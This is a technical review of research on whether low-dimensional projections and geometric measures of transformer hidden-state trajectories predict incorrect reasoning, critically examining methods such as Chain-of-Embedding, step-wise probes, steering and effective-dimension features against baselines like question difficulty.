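# Low-dimensional projections of transformer hidden states as a signal of reasoning instability: what has and has not been shown

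## Hidden states, the paths they trace, and how they are drawn in two dimensions

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers that never appear in the text and make up its hidden states. A list of thousands of numbers is also a point in a space of thousands of dimensions, so the model traces a path through that space as it writes. Several research groups have asked whether the path looks different when the reasoning goes wrong. Since nobody can view a path in 4,096 dimensions, researchers compress it to two or three, usually with PCA, t-SNE or UMAP. Many of them describe what they find in failing answers as "instability", but they use the word for several quite different measurements.

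The simpler way to catch bad reasoning is to read the chain of thought, the intermediate steps that most current models write out before they answer. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) summarises an argument by Korbak and others that on hard enough tasks a transformer has to put its reasoning into this text, so it can be monitored. But the text may omit or misdescribe part of the computation, and some experimental models take their intermediate steps without writing anything. A warning signal in the hidden states could cover those cases.

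### From tokens to hidden states

Llama 3 8B, for example, is an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 32 layers, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, so it represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers.

The model looks up a starting vector for each token of the prompt. Each layer then updates that vector twice. An attention component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network (the MLP) transforms each token's vector on its own. Both components add their result to the vector instead of replacing it. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) describes the running total as a "residual stream", a shared channel that every component reads from and writes to. After the last layer, the model converts the latest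 token's vector into a probability for each of the 128,000 possible next tokens, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

A hidden state is this vector at one layer for one token. A 500-token answer produces 500 × 32 hidden states, or about 65 million numbers. The 70-billion-parameter Llama has a width of 8,192 and the 405-billion one 16,384, while Alibaba's Qwen3-8B has the same 4,096 as the small Llama but 36 layers, according to *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). "The hidden state at layer 20" is slightly ambiguous because it can be read at several places within the layer (Ning and colleagues record six). The usual choice is the residual stream after the MLP has added its update.

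### Two axes, and several sizes of step

Hidden states can be joined into a path in two ways. A token-axis trajectory tracks the hidden state at one layer as the model generates successive tokens. A layer-axis trajectory tracks the hidden state of one token, or an average over tokens, from the first layer to the last. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls the first "horizontal" and the second "vertical".

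Along the token axis, the model applies the same function at every step to a window of hidden states that includes the newest one, so generation fits the textbook definition of a dynamical system, in which the next state is a fixed function of the current state. Along the layer axis, the function changes at each step because every layer has its own weights. A layer-axis path has the same number of points for every answer (about 33 in Llama 3 8B, counting the input), while a token-axis path has as many points as the answer has tokens. A token-axis path also exists before the answer is finished, which lets Masoomi and colleagues make predictions from the first 20% of the tokens, using a single layer three quarters of the way up the model.

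The best-known layer-axis method is Chain-of-Embedding. *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) averages the hidden states of all the answer's tokens at each layer, which gives one path per answer through the layers, from input to output. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) puts change over tokens and change over layers side by side, after rescaling every trace to a common length so that short and long answers can be compared at the same relative position.

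On the token axis a researcher also has to decide what counts as one step.

- **Tokens.** The finest grain. Masoomi and colleagues record every generated token.
- **Sentences.** Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, keep only the final-layer state after each sentence. They found that jumps between sentences are orders of magnitude larger than jumps between tokens, which they put down mostly to syntax, and they discarded the smallest sentence jumps as jitter.
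- **Marked steps.** Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, prompt the model to write "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, and take the hidden state just before each marker. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, instead average all the tokens within a step.
- **Latent steps.** Some models never write the steps at all. In one of them, COCONUT, the last hidden state goes straight back in as the next input, with no token in between. Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*, study COCONUT and a similar model called CODI. Both are built on GPT-2 small, with a width of 768, and both take exactly six latent steps per problem.

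The size of a step between two tokens is not comparable to the size of a step between two paragraphs of algebra, so a result about step size for one unit of text may not hold for another.

### PCA

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a cloud of points spreads out most. Given n hidden states of d numbers each, it goes like this:

1. Centre the data: compute the average hidden state and subtract it from every point.
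2. Compute the covariance matrix, a d × d table. The entry for coordinates i and j is the average product of the two centred coordinates. It is large and positive if they tend to rise together, and near zero if they vary independently.
3. Find the eigenvectors of that matrix. These are d perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue that belongs to each one is the variance of the data along it. Sort them from largest to smallest.
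4. Project: for each point, take its dot product with the top two eigenvectors. The two results are its position on the plot.
5. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of all of them to get that component's share of the variance. With eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1, a plot of the first two components holds 90%.

Hidden states of real models are far less obliging than that. Carson and Reisizadeh pooled about 40,000 sentence-to-sentence transitions from eight models and needed 40 components to reach roughly 50% of the variance, so a plot of the first two must leave out more than half. Masoomi and colleagues asked the question trace by trace: how many components does it take to hold 95% of the variance of a single answer? For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the average was 155 on easy maths problems and 285 on hard ones. (n points can never need more than n − 1 components, so the length of the answer also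 enters into this number.)

A small share of variance doesn't by itself make a projection useless, but PCA ranks directions by spread alone, and whatever distinguishes right answers from wrong ones may lie along a direction with little spread. The projection also depends on how the data are prepared. Ning and colleagues skip the centring to keep the origin in place, which changes the axes. They also often drop the first token of the text, because in Llama its hidden state is so much longer than the others that it can hide their structure. Wang and colleagues plot the average path of all correct answers and the average path of all incorrect ones, with shading for the spread. These averages can be far apart even when the individual answers overlap.

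### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE and UMAP do without fixed directions. Both work out which points are close neighbours in the full space, and then arrange dots on a page so that neighbours end up near each other.

t-SNE converts distances into probabilities. For each point, close points get a high probability of being its neighbour and distant points almost none. The method computes a second set of probabilities from the positions of the dots on the page, and shifts the dots little by little until the two sets agree as well as they can. UMAP builds an explicit graph: it links each point to its nearest neighbours, with weaker links for longer distances, and then lays the graph out as if the links were springs. Linked dots pull together, and randomly chosen unlinked pairs push apart.

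t-SNE and UMAP plots depend on settings the user chooses. The number of neighbours (t-SNE's version is called perplexity) determines whether the plot emphasises small local clumps or the broader arrangement. UMAP's minimum distance sets how tightly the dots can pack. The layout can start from a random scatter or from a rough first map, such as a PCA plot, and a random seed controls the remaining randomness. Duraipandian and colleagues set their seed to 42. Different settings can give visibly different pictures of the same data. PCA has none of these settings, and two runs on the same points give the same picture, except that an axis may be mirrored.

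The axes of a t-SNE or UMAP plot have no units, and the gap between two clusters is a poor guide to their distance in the full space. Both methods also ignore the order of the points, which is a problem for trajectories. Duraipandian and colleagues combine the latent states of all problems into one list, reduce their dimensionality, and restore the order afterwards. The line joining the points looks like a path, but its smoothness or jaggedness comes from a layout that ignored sequence. The researchers therefore use these plots only for illustration and compute every measurement on the original vectors. This is a sensible precaution because PCA and UMAP can also produce arcs and clusters from data that contain none.

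### Supervised projections, probes and AUROC

Unlike ordinary PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, a supervised projection uses information about which answers were correct. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) build one for their method TRACED in *Beyond Scalars*. They compute one covariance matrix for the moves between successive tokens in correct traces and another for those in incorrect traces. They then rescale the second matrix to the size of the first, subtract it from the first, and keep the top eight eigenvectors of the difference. Correct traces move a lot in these directions and incorrect ones comparatively little, so when correct traces turn out to travel further along these axes, part of the result comes from the choice of axes.

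GeoReason, the method of Alvarez and Baheri, re-centres each trace on its own correct steps. It then finds directions in which first errors lie far from the correct steps, penalising directions in which correct steps already vary. This requires correctness labels for the trace being examined, so Alvarez and Baheri call the labelled version a "diagnostic upper bound" and train a second network to imitate it from raw hidden states alone.

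A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a hidden state, usually by comparing a weighted sum of the state's numbers with a threshold. Sun and colleagues train probes to identify which numbered step the model has reached, and similar classifiers to predict whether the final answer will be right. A linear probe with 4,096 weights and only a few hundred training answers can usually fit any labelling of them, even a random one, so it has to be tested on answers it was not trained on. When Sun and colleagues shuffled the step numbers as a check, average probe accuracy was 0.59, against 0.83 to 0.93 for real step numbers on freely formatted answers. Masoomi and colleagues sample several answers to each question and put them all in either the training set or the test set, so that a probe cannot do well just by identifying which question was asked.

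A probe can use a direction that accounts for only a tiny fraction of the variance in the hidden states. A probe that predicts correctness accurately therefore shows that the hidden states contain information about correctness, but it does not establish whether any two-dimensional plot would show that information.

The standard metric for such classifiers is AUROC, the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1.0, and a value below 0.5 means that the method tends to score incorrect answers higher. The best result of Sun and colleagues is 0.87, which means that their classifier scores the correct answer higher in about 87 of 100 such pairs.

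AUROC does not depend on the share of correct answers, so it is useful for comparing models of different ability, but it does depend on which answers go into the pairs. In the experiment by Masoomi and colleagues, half of the questions were easy and half were hard, and the 7-billion-parameter model answered 96% of the easy ones and 48% of the hard ones correctly. A score that recorded only whether a question was easy or hard would reach an AUROC of about 0.80 on those answers, with ties counted as half. Any claim about the path itself has to be judged against that baseline.

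### What "instability" has meant

Some of the papers below use the term "instability", while others use "stability", "smoothness" or "divergence". One of the measurements, from *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), requires no hidden states, only the probabilities that the model assigns to its next token.

| Meaning | The formula in words | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
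| Large steps | Distance between one hidden state and the next. Added up over the trace, this is the arc length | Duraipandian and colleagues; Alvarez and Baheri, as one feature of several |
| Growing steps | Logarithm of the length of one step divided by the length of the step before | Duraipandian and colleagues |
| Sharp turns | Cosine of the angle between one move and the next: +1 is straight on, −1 a reversal | Duraipandian and colleagues; Alvarez and Baheri |
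| Curvature | Area of the parallelogram spanned by a move and the change in that move, divided by the cube of the move's length, then averaged over the trace | Jiang and colleagues |
| Angle between layers | Angle between the hidden states of adjacent layers, divided by the angle between the first layer's and the last layer's, then averaged | Wang and colleagues |
| Departure from a reference path | Average squared distance from a step's position, move and change of move to those of correct steps; or distance from an ideal path derived from correct answers | Alvarez and Baheri; Sun and colleagues |
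| Sensitivity to perturbation | Add a little noise to the prompt's vectors, run the model again, and track the distance between the two paths | Jaca and colleagues; Duraipandian and colleagues |
| Abrupt change in output probabilities | Difference between successive next-token distributions, plus the uncertainty (entropy) of the current one; the largest value in the trace counts | Chen and colleagues |

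Several of these measures differ more than their names suggest. The angle that Wang and colleagues measure is between two positions as seen from the origin, rather than between two moves, so a path can zigzag sharply far from the origin and still score low. The two layer-axis measures also disagreed on their data, where incorrect answers had larger angles, which they call "more unstable", but smaller steps.

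For a turn of angle θ, the curvature formula of Jiang and colleagues gives the length of the next step times sin θ, divided by the square of the current step's length. If every step shrinks by half and every turn stays the same, curvature doubles, so the measure is not scale-invariant, although Jiang and colleagues describe it that way. A path that merely slows down will therefore look more "unstable", while an exact about-turn scores zero. They pair curvature with a measure of progress, the straight-line distance from start to end divided by the number of tokens, which is related to directness but depends explicitly on length.

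Sensitivity to perturbation is the closest to what a physicist would mean by instability. In a chaotic system, two nearby paths separate exponentially at a rate called the Lyapunov exponent. Jaca and colleagues add a random perturbation of fixed size to the prompt's vectors and report strong sensitivity, with the separation growing in jumps, as a general property of how these models generate text. Sensitivity is therefore unlikely to mark failure unless failing answers turn out to be more sensitive than others. Duraipandian and colleagues use the "growing steps" measure in place of the Lyapunov exponent when they do not want to run the model again. This measure follows only one path, so a point that speeds up along a straight line scores as locally diverging whether or not its neighbours move with it. Its sum over a whole trace reduces to the logarithm of the ratio of the last step's length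 to the first's.

Chen and colleagues compute their signal by adding two terms with equal weight. The term for change between distributions cannot exceed 0.69, while the entropy of the 50 candidate tokens they record can reach 3.9. A high peak may therefore reflect uncertainty about the next token as easily as an abrupt shift.

None of the measurements comes with an independent record of when reasoning was unstable. Most studies rely on the final answer instead. Chen and colleagues compare the last number in the output of a maths problem with the reference, and Masoomi and colleagues use a symbolic checker. Sun and colleagues group their trajectories by whether the final answer is correct, and *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning* (2025) also sorts COCONUT's latent paths into correct and incorrect before comparing their shapes. Alvarez and Baheri are an exception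 because their data have a label for each step, although they count every step after the first error as wrong, even one that looks sound.

A wrong final answer can come from a misread question, an arithmetic slip in the last line, a loop, or a length limit (128 new tokens in Chen and colleagues' main experiments) that cuts the model off before it finishes. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) states that "an endpoint label does not identify a unique failure route." A right answer does not guarantee a steady route either. Duraipandian and colleagues do not treat their measure of turning as a measure of reasoning quality, because they argue that effective reasoning may involve branching, revision or exploring several solutions.

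## The case that hidden-state paths reveal failing reasoning

Researchers who make this case describe reasoning as a path through the space of hidden states, and they think incorrect solutions follow different paths from correct ones. If so, a monitor that tracks the path could catch a failure, perhaps before the answer appears. Sun and colleagues make the strongest form of the claim, that correctness shows both in where the model ends up and in "how it gets there".

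A probe that predicts correctness from a single hidden state doesn't use the path. A claim about paths therefore requires evidence that the full path predicts failure better than its final hidden state alone.

### Drift, noise and hidden regimes

Early work on these paths studied their shape rather than errors. Hosseini and Fedorenko reported in 2023 that the path of a sentence becomes straighter from one layer of a language model to the next. In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to predict paths through the layers with simple rules. They cut Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks, fed thousands of them to GPT-2 medium (24 layers, a width of 1,024), and followed the last token of each chunk through the layers.

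The paths formed a tight bundle. Sarfati and colleagues could estimate the positions several layers later by rotating and stretching the whole cloud of points at one layer. The errors looked like Gaussian noise whose variance grew by about 20% per layer. A linear classifier distinguished the estimated positions from the real ones with only 46% to 61% accuracy.

The noise term stands for whatever the linear rule misses, not for randomness in the model, since the same text always produces the same path. In one control, chunks of random tokens formed their own bundle, close to the one for English. In another, which used a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, the paths ran straight and nearly parallel. So training creates the characteristic curve, but even random tokens follow a version of it. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a text lies in how its path deviates from the common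 one, but they did not examine whether the model's outputs were right.

Carson and Reisizadeh took the same physics to the token axis and to reasoning. They collected about 9,800 chains of thought from eight models, on questions about maths, common sense and general knowledge, and described the movement from sentence to sentence with a stochastic differential equation:

dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW

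Here h is the hidden state and μ is the drift, the average direction h moves from its current point. dW is random noise, and B sets its size and shape. Z is the hidden regime, which is the mode the model is in at a given moment. There are a few modes, each with its own drift and noise, and the model can switch between them.

To find the regimes, they first fitted a single linear rule that predicts the next sentence's state from the current one, which explained about 51% of the variance. The remaining errors formed several clusters, rather than the single cluster expected from one kind of noise. They projected these errors onto 40 principal components and fitted a mixture of Gaussians, choosing four clusters by the usual criteria. Each cluster became a regime with its own linear rule. On new trajectories, this switching model explained 68% of the variance according to the main text and 74%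 according to the ablation table, compared with 58% for a version with only one regime.

Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the four regimes correspond to breaking a problem down, putting an answer together, exploring, and getting stuck in failure loops. They never compared the regimes with whether the answers were right, so "failure loop" is only a label for a cluster. The data also mix eight models whose hidden states differ in width, and Carson and Reisizadeh do not explain how they brought them into one space. The clusters may simply reflect differences in how each model's hidden states move. Their transfer test is consistent with this, since a switching model fitted to Llama 2 70B on maths problems explained 73% of the variance for Llama and 48% for Mistral 7B on the same problems.

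A separate experiment tied regimes to an outcome. Llama 2 70B and Gemma 7B wrote about 3,000 chains of roughly 50 sentences on topics such as vaccination and conspiracy theories. Some chains contained misleading prompts at chosen steps. After each sentence, the researchers asked the model whether the false claim was true and computed a belief score, P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). A switching model with three regimes correctly predicted whether the final score would be above or below 0.5 in 88% of cases for Llama and 85% for Gemma. A small recurrent neural network was correct in 68% and 65% of cases.

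This is evidence that a simple model of the path can track a language model as misleading prompts lead it into a falsehood. However, the chains came in pairs, one neutral and one with misleading prompts, and Carson and Reisizadeh do not report how well one could do by knowing only whether a chain had misleading prompts. Accepting planted misinformation is also a different failure from making a mistake in a maths problem.

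### A longer way through the layers

Chain-of-Embedding, the layer-axis method of Wang and colleagues, addresses correctness directly. They start from an analogy with human psychology, in which quick intuition makes more mistakes than slow deliberation, and guess that a correct answer should take a more roundabout path through the layers. With h₀ as the averaged state at the input and h_L as the one after the last of L layers, their measure of size is:

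Mag = (1/L) × Σ ‖h_{l+1} − h_l‖ / ‖h_L − h₀‖

The sum is the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. Apart from the factor 1/L, this is the inverse of directness. On four question sets (maths, theorem questions, general knowledge and reading comprehension), Qwen2-7B's correct answers had a higher Mag than its incorrect ones, so the correct answers followed less direct paths. They also had smaller angles between the states of adjacent layers.

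Wang and colleagues combine size and angle into a score in two ways. CoE-R subtracts the relative angle of each layer's step from its relative length, then averages the results over the layers. CoE-C treats each step as an arrow on a plane, with the step's length and angle, and takes the length of the average arrow. Neither score needs examples labelled correct or incorrect, which would be a big practical advantage if the scores worked well.

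According to Wang and colleagues, the distributions of these features for correct and incorrect answers "do not overlap". A simple threshold should then classify answers almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1. When Masoomi and colleagues ran the released code on complete answers to maths problems, CoE-R reached an AUROC of 0.51 with the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.75 with the 7-billion-parameter one. CoE-C reached 0.75 and 0.76 respectively. Wang and colleagues plotted different models and questions, but 0.76 is far below what distributions that do not overlap would produce.

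### Late steps in grade-school maths

Sun and colleagues make the most complete version of the case. They use three versions of Llama 3.1 8B: the base model, the instruction-tuned model ("Instruct") and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning text. The problems come mainly from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,473 training and 1,319 test questions. The model writes one answer per question and always picks the most probable token, so repeated runs would give the same text. The prompt asks for a marker before the final answer as well as the "Step" markers, and Sun and colleagues read the hidden state just before each marker.

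They first show that linear probes can identify from these states how far the solution has progressed. At every layer, a probe identifies the state before "Step 1" with over 99% accuracy. For "Step 5", accuracy is only 58% to 77% at the input and takes more than six layers to exceed 90%. The base model already has this structure, and probes trained on one version of Llama mostly exceed 90% accuracy on the others.

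The result for "Step 1" is less impressive than it looks, because that state comes at the end of the prompt, where the wording is the same for every question. For later steps, the state before "Step 4", for example, might only encode the number the model is about to write. Sun and colleagues tested this by dropping the format instructions and applying the same probes at paragraph breaks, line breaks and sentence ends. The best layers still reached at least 84% on answers without any step markers, so the hidden states seem to encode the model's progress even when it doesn't number its steps.

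Sun and colleagues colour the points in their t-SNE plot by step number, and the clusters become more distinct from layer to layer. This illustrates that hidden states contain information about progress, but the plot doesn't show which answers were right.

The evidence on correctness begins with distances. For the Instruct model, they measured how far the final-layer state moves from one marker to the next:

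| Move | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.11 | 169.83 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.91 | 75.65 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.01 | 101.62 |

The first move is, on average, nearly the same length in correct and incorrect solutions. The last move is about 12% shorter in incorrect solutions, and the 95% confidence intervals of the two averages do not overlap. Cosine distance shows the same pattern, with an average last move of 0.35 for correct solutions and 0.29 for incorrect ones. The pattern also holds among training problems that the model answered in exactly four steps, and Sun and colleagues report similar results for other step counts.

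If instability means large steps, the failing solutions here are the more stable ones, although other studies find the opposite. The non-overlapping confidence intervals apply only to the averages, so most individual distances may still fall in the same range.

### The path and its end point

To predict whether individual answers are correct, Sun and colleagues train a logistic regression on answers labeled as correct or incorrect. Its main input combines the hidden state just before the answer marker with the last change in hidden state between steps. PCA first reduces this input to 128 dimensions. That is far more than a two-dimensional plot shows, and the regression uses the labels to weight each dimension.

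These late-step features have an average AUROC of 0.83 across layers, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for features from the first two or three steps. In a single run, the AUROC peaks at 0.87 in layer 29. Over three random seeds, the best-layer AUROC is 0.852, with a spread of 0.039.

Two baselines put this in context. The number of steps alone gives 0.649. The second baseline uses the "logit lens", which converts a hidden state from inside the model into next-token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. From these probabilities the classifier gets the entropy, the probability of the top token and the rank of the answer marker, and it reaches 0.765. Sun and colleagues also resampled the data to balance the lengths of correct and incorrect answers, and the late-step features still reached 0.847. Solution length, at least as they balanced it, therefore doesn't account for the result. (Length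 is a wider problem for this kind of research.)

The evidence that the path itself matters is much weaker. Sun and colleagues point out that their strongest predictors include the difference between steps, and in the single run the late-step features outperform the end state alone, averaging 0.83 across layers against 0.81. The appendix repeats the comparison with three seeds. The end state alone, after PCA, reaches 0.859 at its best layer, and adding the last step-to-step difference gives 0.853. This gap is well within the spread, so the path adds nothing detectable. The experiment supports the claim that hidden states carry information about correctness, but not the claim that the path carries information missing from the end state.

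They describe the classifier as predicting correctness "mid-reasoning", but it needs the state just before the answer marker, when the model has already finished its last step. In a grade-school word problem, that step will usually contain the number the model then gives as its answer.

Transfer is the other weak point. Sun and colleagues applied the classifier to MATH-500 (500 harder maths problems), to MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), and to GSM8K again without the format instructions:

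| Test data | AUROC of the correctness classifier | Step probes, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, fixed format | 0.87 | |
| MATH-500 | 0.73 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| MMLU | 0.64 | 0.85 or higher |
| GSM8K, free format | 0.60 | 0.83 to 0.93 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the geometry of progress is general, while the geometry of correctness depends on the kinds of mistakes a task tends to produce. That could explain the MMLU result, but not the last row, where only the answer layout changed and the problems and model stayed the same. The AUROC of 0.60 is below the 0.649 that step count alone achieved on the original format. The classifier has probably learned something about how right and wrong answers look just before an answer marker in one particular layout, and a monitor in ordinary use could not rely on seeing that layout.

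### Steering failing solutions back

If a departure from the usual path causes an error, pushing the model back to that path should prevent the error. Sun and colleagues tried two kinds of intervention on the Instruct model.

In the first, the classifier decides when to intervene, and it flagged 12.3% of the test answers. For these, the intervention was either text inserted just before the answer marker to make the model check its work, or a slight shift of the hidden states away from the direction associated with finishing. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

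| Intervention | On every answer | On flagged answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Insert another "Step" | −1.59 | +0.91 |
| Insert "Let me double-check this step by step" | −11.70 | +0.23 |
| Insert "Wait, let me double check" | −30.50 | −0.68 |
| Insert "Hmm, let me think about this more carefully" | −36.00 | −0.61 |
| Shift the last five layers | +0.45 | +0.76 |
| Shift five middle layers | +0.38 | +0.76 |

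Sun and colleagues emphasise that intervening selectively improves accuracy by up to 35.4 points over intervening on every answer. Most of that improvement comes from not applying a harmful intervention to 88% of the answers. Compared with not intervening at all, the best gain is 0.91 points, and two of the six interventions still lower accuracy.

The classifier does contribute something, though. Adding "Hmm" to a random 12.3% of answers would be expected to lower accuracy by about 4.4 points, but adding it to the flagged answers lowered it by only 0.61. Adding "Step" to random answers would have lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points, while adding it to flagged ones raised it by 0.91. With "Step", the model corrected 26 of the 90 flagged wrong answers and changed 14 right ones to wrong, a net gain of 12 answers in 1,319. About 162 answers must have been flagged, so more than four in ten of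 them were already right.

The second kind of intervention follows the path more closely. From correct training solutions, Sun and colleagues compute an "ideal trajectory":

1. Project the final-layer state before each step marker onto 128 principal components.
2. Average the projected states of correct solutions separately for step 1, step 2 and so on.
3. While the model solves a new problem, measure the distance from its current state to the average for that step, and keep a running total of these distances.
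4. If either number exceeds a threshold, which they tuned on separate data, move the state towards the average along the 32 leading components.

They report the results as percentages, by the number of steps in the original solution. The counts in the table are the smallest whole numbers that fit these percentages:

| Steps | Answers | Accuracy before (%) | Change (points) | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
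|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 96.0 | 0 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 95 |
| 3 | 311 | 89.7 | 0 | 6 of 32 | 6 of 279 |
| 4 | 333 | 85.9 | −1.2 | 13 of 47 | 17 of 286 |
| 5 | 235 | 82.1 | 0 | 7 of 42 | 7 of 193 |
| 6 | 171 | 75.4 | +7.6 | 14 of 42 | 1 of 129 |
| 7 | 65 | 67.7 | +7.7 | 6 of 21 | 1 of 44 |
| 8 | 31 | 77.4 | −3.2 | 1 of 7 | 2 of 24 |

Sun and colleagues conclude from the gains at six and seven steps that steering helps most with long, error-prone solutions, but results got worse at eight steps. Across all rows, by these counts, steering fixed 49 answers and spoiled 36. That is a net gain of 13 in 1,245, or about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

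The six-step row is harder to dismiss, because steering fixed 14 answers and spoiled only one. But the theory doesn't explain why steering would work at six steps and fail at four and eight. Sun and colleagues also report no control in which they push the states towards another target, such as an average over incorrect solutions. Without one, it's hard to know whether the ideal trajectory matters or whether any small push makes the model redo part of its work, with mixed results.

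Steering along the finishing direction has clearer effects on length. Moderate pushes make solutions longer or shorter with little loss of accuracy, while strong ones make the model repeat itself in loops. A push derived from GSM8K also raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 38.2%, a gain of nine problems out of 500. This is good evidence that the direction influences when the model stops, but little evidence of a direction for correctness.

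### Effective dimension and difficulty

Masoomi and colleagues claim to detect success or failure much earlier in an answer. They used 86 MATH500 problems, half from the lowest difficulty level and half from the highest. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, each answered every problem three times with some randomness, giving 258 answers per model.

Their first result concerns difficulty. It uses what they call the effective dimension, the number of principal components needed to account for 95% of an answer's variance. They prove that, for a fixed number of dimensions, the effective dimension is highest when the variance is spread evenly across all of them.

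Effective dimension was higher for hard problems at every model size. It averaged 133 for easy problems and 186 for hard ones in the smallest model, and 127 and 206 in the middle one; the figures for the largest model are given earlier. It predicted whether a problem was easy or hard with AUROCs of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96 in the three models. The results barely changed at neighbouring layers, or when Masoomi and colleagues removed answers that hit the 1,200-token limit.

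Masoomi and colleagues also tried the participation ratio, a related count that gives more weight to the large components. By that measure, hard problems used only about 2.5, 4.1 and 5.4 more dimensions than easy ones. Most of the extra dimensions must therefore be small components, too far down the list to appear in a plot of the first two. The number of tokens also limits effective dimension, but they do not compare the two.

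### Predicting correctness from the first fifth of an answer

For correctness, Masoomi and colleagues project each answer onto 15 principal components and compute seven features from the part of the answer seen so far:

- the average position
- the spread of positions along each component
- the first state
- the latest state
- the average velocity
- the average speed
- the variation in speed

The first five features have 15 values each and the last two have one each, so the logistic regression takes 77 numbers as input. Only the two speed values depend on how far the state moves between tokens. As Masoomi and colleagues acknowledge, the average velocity is the difference between the latest state and the first, divided by the number of moves. The other features describe where the answer's hidden states are and how widely they spread. Masoomi and colleagues don't report results for each feature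 separately, so the experiment doesn't show whether movement contributes anything.

Using the first 20% of an answer's tokens, the classifier reached AUROCs of 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88 for the three models in order of size. Using complete answers, it reached 0.88, 0.85 and 0.90. Because the first 20% is known only after the answer ends, Masoomi and colleagues also tested a fixed window of 64 tokens and got 0.88, 0.80 and 0.84.

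They then compared their features with Chain-of-Embedding and with LLM-Check, a set of scores for detecting hallucinations that Sriramanan and others published in 2024. The last row, which is not from their paper, adds the score described earlier that records only whether a problem is easy or hard.

| Score | 0.5B, first 20% | 0.5B, complete | 7B, first 20% | 7B, complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven features | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
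| LLM-Check, hidden states | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| LLM-Check, attention | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| LLM-Check, entropy in a window | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| CoE-C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| CoE-R | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Easy or hard | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

(The Chain-of-Embedding scores for the smallest model come from a separate set of 430 answers, on which the seven features reached 0.84 and 0.87.)

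The seven features score highest in every column, but the comparison favours them because their classifier was trained on labelled answers to the same kind of problem. Chain-of-Embedding uses no labels, and LLM-Check uses them at most to choose the layer. Even so, the features lead LLM-Check's hidden-state score by only 0.01 on the first 20% of an answer. On complete answers from the largest model, the lead grows to 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.17. Chain-of-Embedding was designed for complete answers, so its poor early results are to be expected.

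The table also shows how uncertain the numbers are. For the smallest model, the AUROC from the first 20% is 0.88 in the main analysis and 0.82 here. Both analyses use the same answers and differ only in how they divide them into training and test sets. The second figure falls outside the interval of 0.85 to 0.91 that Masoomi and colleagues give for the first.

### Failing attempts or hard questions

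A classifier can do well on this mix of problems by identifying the hard ones, without detecting anything wrong with a particular attempt. Difficulty alone can achieve at least the easy-or-hard score, which is 0.78 for the smallest model, 0.84 for the middle one and 0.80 for the largest. With the first 20% of the tokens, the features do worse than this for the middle model (0.77). For the smallest model, the 0.82 in the comparison has a 95% interval of 0.76 to 0.88, which includes the easy-or-hard score. The features clearly beat that score only for the largest model (0.90 against 0.80).

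Even that margin might not come from failing attempts, because problems at the same level vary in difficulty. Masoomi and colleagues note that for most questions all three answers had the same outcome. A score based only on how often the model solves each question would reach at least 0.87 on the largest model's answers, and close to 1.0 if mixed outcomes were rare.

The classifier could still detect that a new question looks hard, even if all answers to each question are kept on the same side of the split. One of its features, the first state, comes from the start of the answer, when the model has processed little besides the question.

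AUROC makes the problem worse because it compares correct answers with incorrect ones, and most of those pairs involve two different questions. A test set here holds about 17 questions, or 51 answers. If fewer than half of the questions have mixed outcomes, at most about 3% of the pairs come from the same question. The classifier could rank all of those pairs wrongly and still score above 0.85.

Masoomi and colleagues mainly suggest generating several solutions to one problem and using the early path to decide which to continue. This requires a score that can rank attempts at the same problem. They consider their per-question results too limited to be more than descriptive, and leave any practical gain to future work. A score that recognises hard questions could still help decide how much computation to use on each.

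Sun and colleagues' experiment has a stricter form of the same limitation. Their model gives one answer per question, so every pair behind the 0.87 compares answers to two different questions. They have some evidence against a pure difficulty effect, because the first steps, which directly follow the question, give only 0.63. A classifier that just recognised hard questions would probably do better there. The later states contain additional information, which could be a trace of the error itself or signs of difficulty that emerge only as the model works.

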